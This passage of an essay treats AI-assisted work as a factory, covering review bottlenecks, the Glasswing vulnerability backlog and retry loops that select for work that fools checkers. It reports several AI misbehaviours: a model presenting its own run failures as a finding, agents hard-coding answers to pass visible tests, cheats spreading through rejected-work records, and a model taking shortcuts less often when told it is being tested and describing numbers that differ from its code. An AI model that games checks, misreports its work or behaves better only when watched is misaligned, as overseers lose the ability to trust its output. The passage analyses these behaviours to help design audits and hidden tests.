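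An increase of that size can overwhelm a team even if the number of pull requests stays the same. Suppose reviews used to take up half the time that reviewers had for them. A 91% increase raises that share to 95.5%. The average number of pull requests waiting or under review then rises from one to about 21, according to the simple queue formula for a factory stage.

An AI reviewer can reduce the load, but its errors limit how much. Suppose agents write 100 changes that pass their tests, and 16.7% of them are wrong, the share of passing Django patches that the stricter tests reject. The company adds Opus at medium effort as a reviewer, and a person who makes no mistakes also reviews some of the changes.

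| Changes the person reviews | Human reviews | Wrong changes that ship |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 0 |
| Those the AI reviewer accepts | 86 | 0 |
| Those the AI reviewer rejects | 14 | 8 |

Screening out the rejected changes saves the person only 14 reviews in 100. Letting the accepted changes ship unread saves far more, but almost half of the wrong changes then reach users. That may be acceptable for an internal tool but not for a payment system.

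Partly correct work also takes up human time. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees, but the work on every task would have needed rejection or revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could have missed the mistake. However, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models, including the two newer ones in the title, attempted tasks from Epoch's work, and again none met the standard for employees.

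The clearest case of a human bottleneck is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets security researchers use its strongest models to find software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By early November 2026, the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349.

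| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

At the average rate of the first seven months, about 31 fixes a month, the maintainers would need 13 years to work through the 4,866 reports. The backlog was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

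These figures probably understate the number of repairs. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without any entry in the public ledger. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to fix the flaws. But even if the true number of repairs were ten times the recorded number, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

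Confirming the flaws is a bottleneck as well. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company offered a new scanner that lets maintainers sort the findings themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

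This moves the work to maintainers, who have the least time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received through Glasswing. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low in severity. The factory rule is to inspect just before the bottleneck, so that it handles only good units. If maintainers are the bottleneck, reports should be screened before they reach them, even if that delays some real findings.

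### Work shaped to pass the check

A retry loop can select for work that fools the checker, even if the worker is not trying to fool it. Suppose a worker cannot do a certain step, so every attempt is wrong, and the checker rejects 80% of them. The loop still ends with an accepted answer, after five attempts on average, and that answer is always wrong. Requiring three independent checks of this kind would raise the average to 125 attempts, but the accepted answer would still be wrong.

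A limit on attempts prevents most of this. Suppose 1% of steps are impossible for the worker, and it gets the others right 95% of the time. Possible steps fail a check less than 9% of the time, so they are rarely rejected three times in a row. After three rejections, the step has an 89% chance of being impossible for that worker, and the company should give it to a stronger worker or a person.

The problem is worse when the worker can see how the checker decides. If a coding agent is told that its program fails on the input 17, it can correct the method or add a line that returns the expected answer for 17, and either version will pass. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes does not apply to the second version, because the agent wrote it to pass the check.

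Rejecting cheated work may not stop cheating from spreading. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of the workers who saw a rejected cheat still went on to cheat. The check kept most of the cheats out of the accepted output, but later workers learned how to cheat from its record of rejected ones.

Models may also behave better when they know someone is testing them. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. If they hold up, a company that measures a worker's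 error rate in an obvious test will underestimate the rate in ordinary use.

In some runs, Fable 5.2 also gave numbers in its description of the solution that differed slightly from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader of raising false alarms. A checker should therefore read and run the code, because a checker that reads only the worker's summary can pass a program that doesn't match it.

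Hidden tests help measure how much accepted work satisfies only the visible check. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 patches, written by 39 agents, that passed the original tests on the benchmark that supplied the Django patches. Stricter tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6%. Some of those patches contain honest mistakes, and some of the stricter tests may be too strict, so this is not a rate of cheating. A company can make the same comparison by hiding a fifth of its tests from the workers and using them only to audit accepted output. If it starts giving the workers the results as feedback, it will need new hidden tests.
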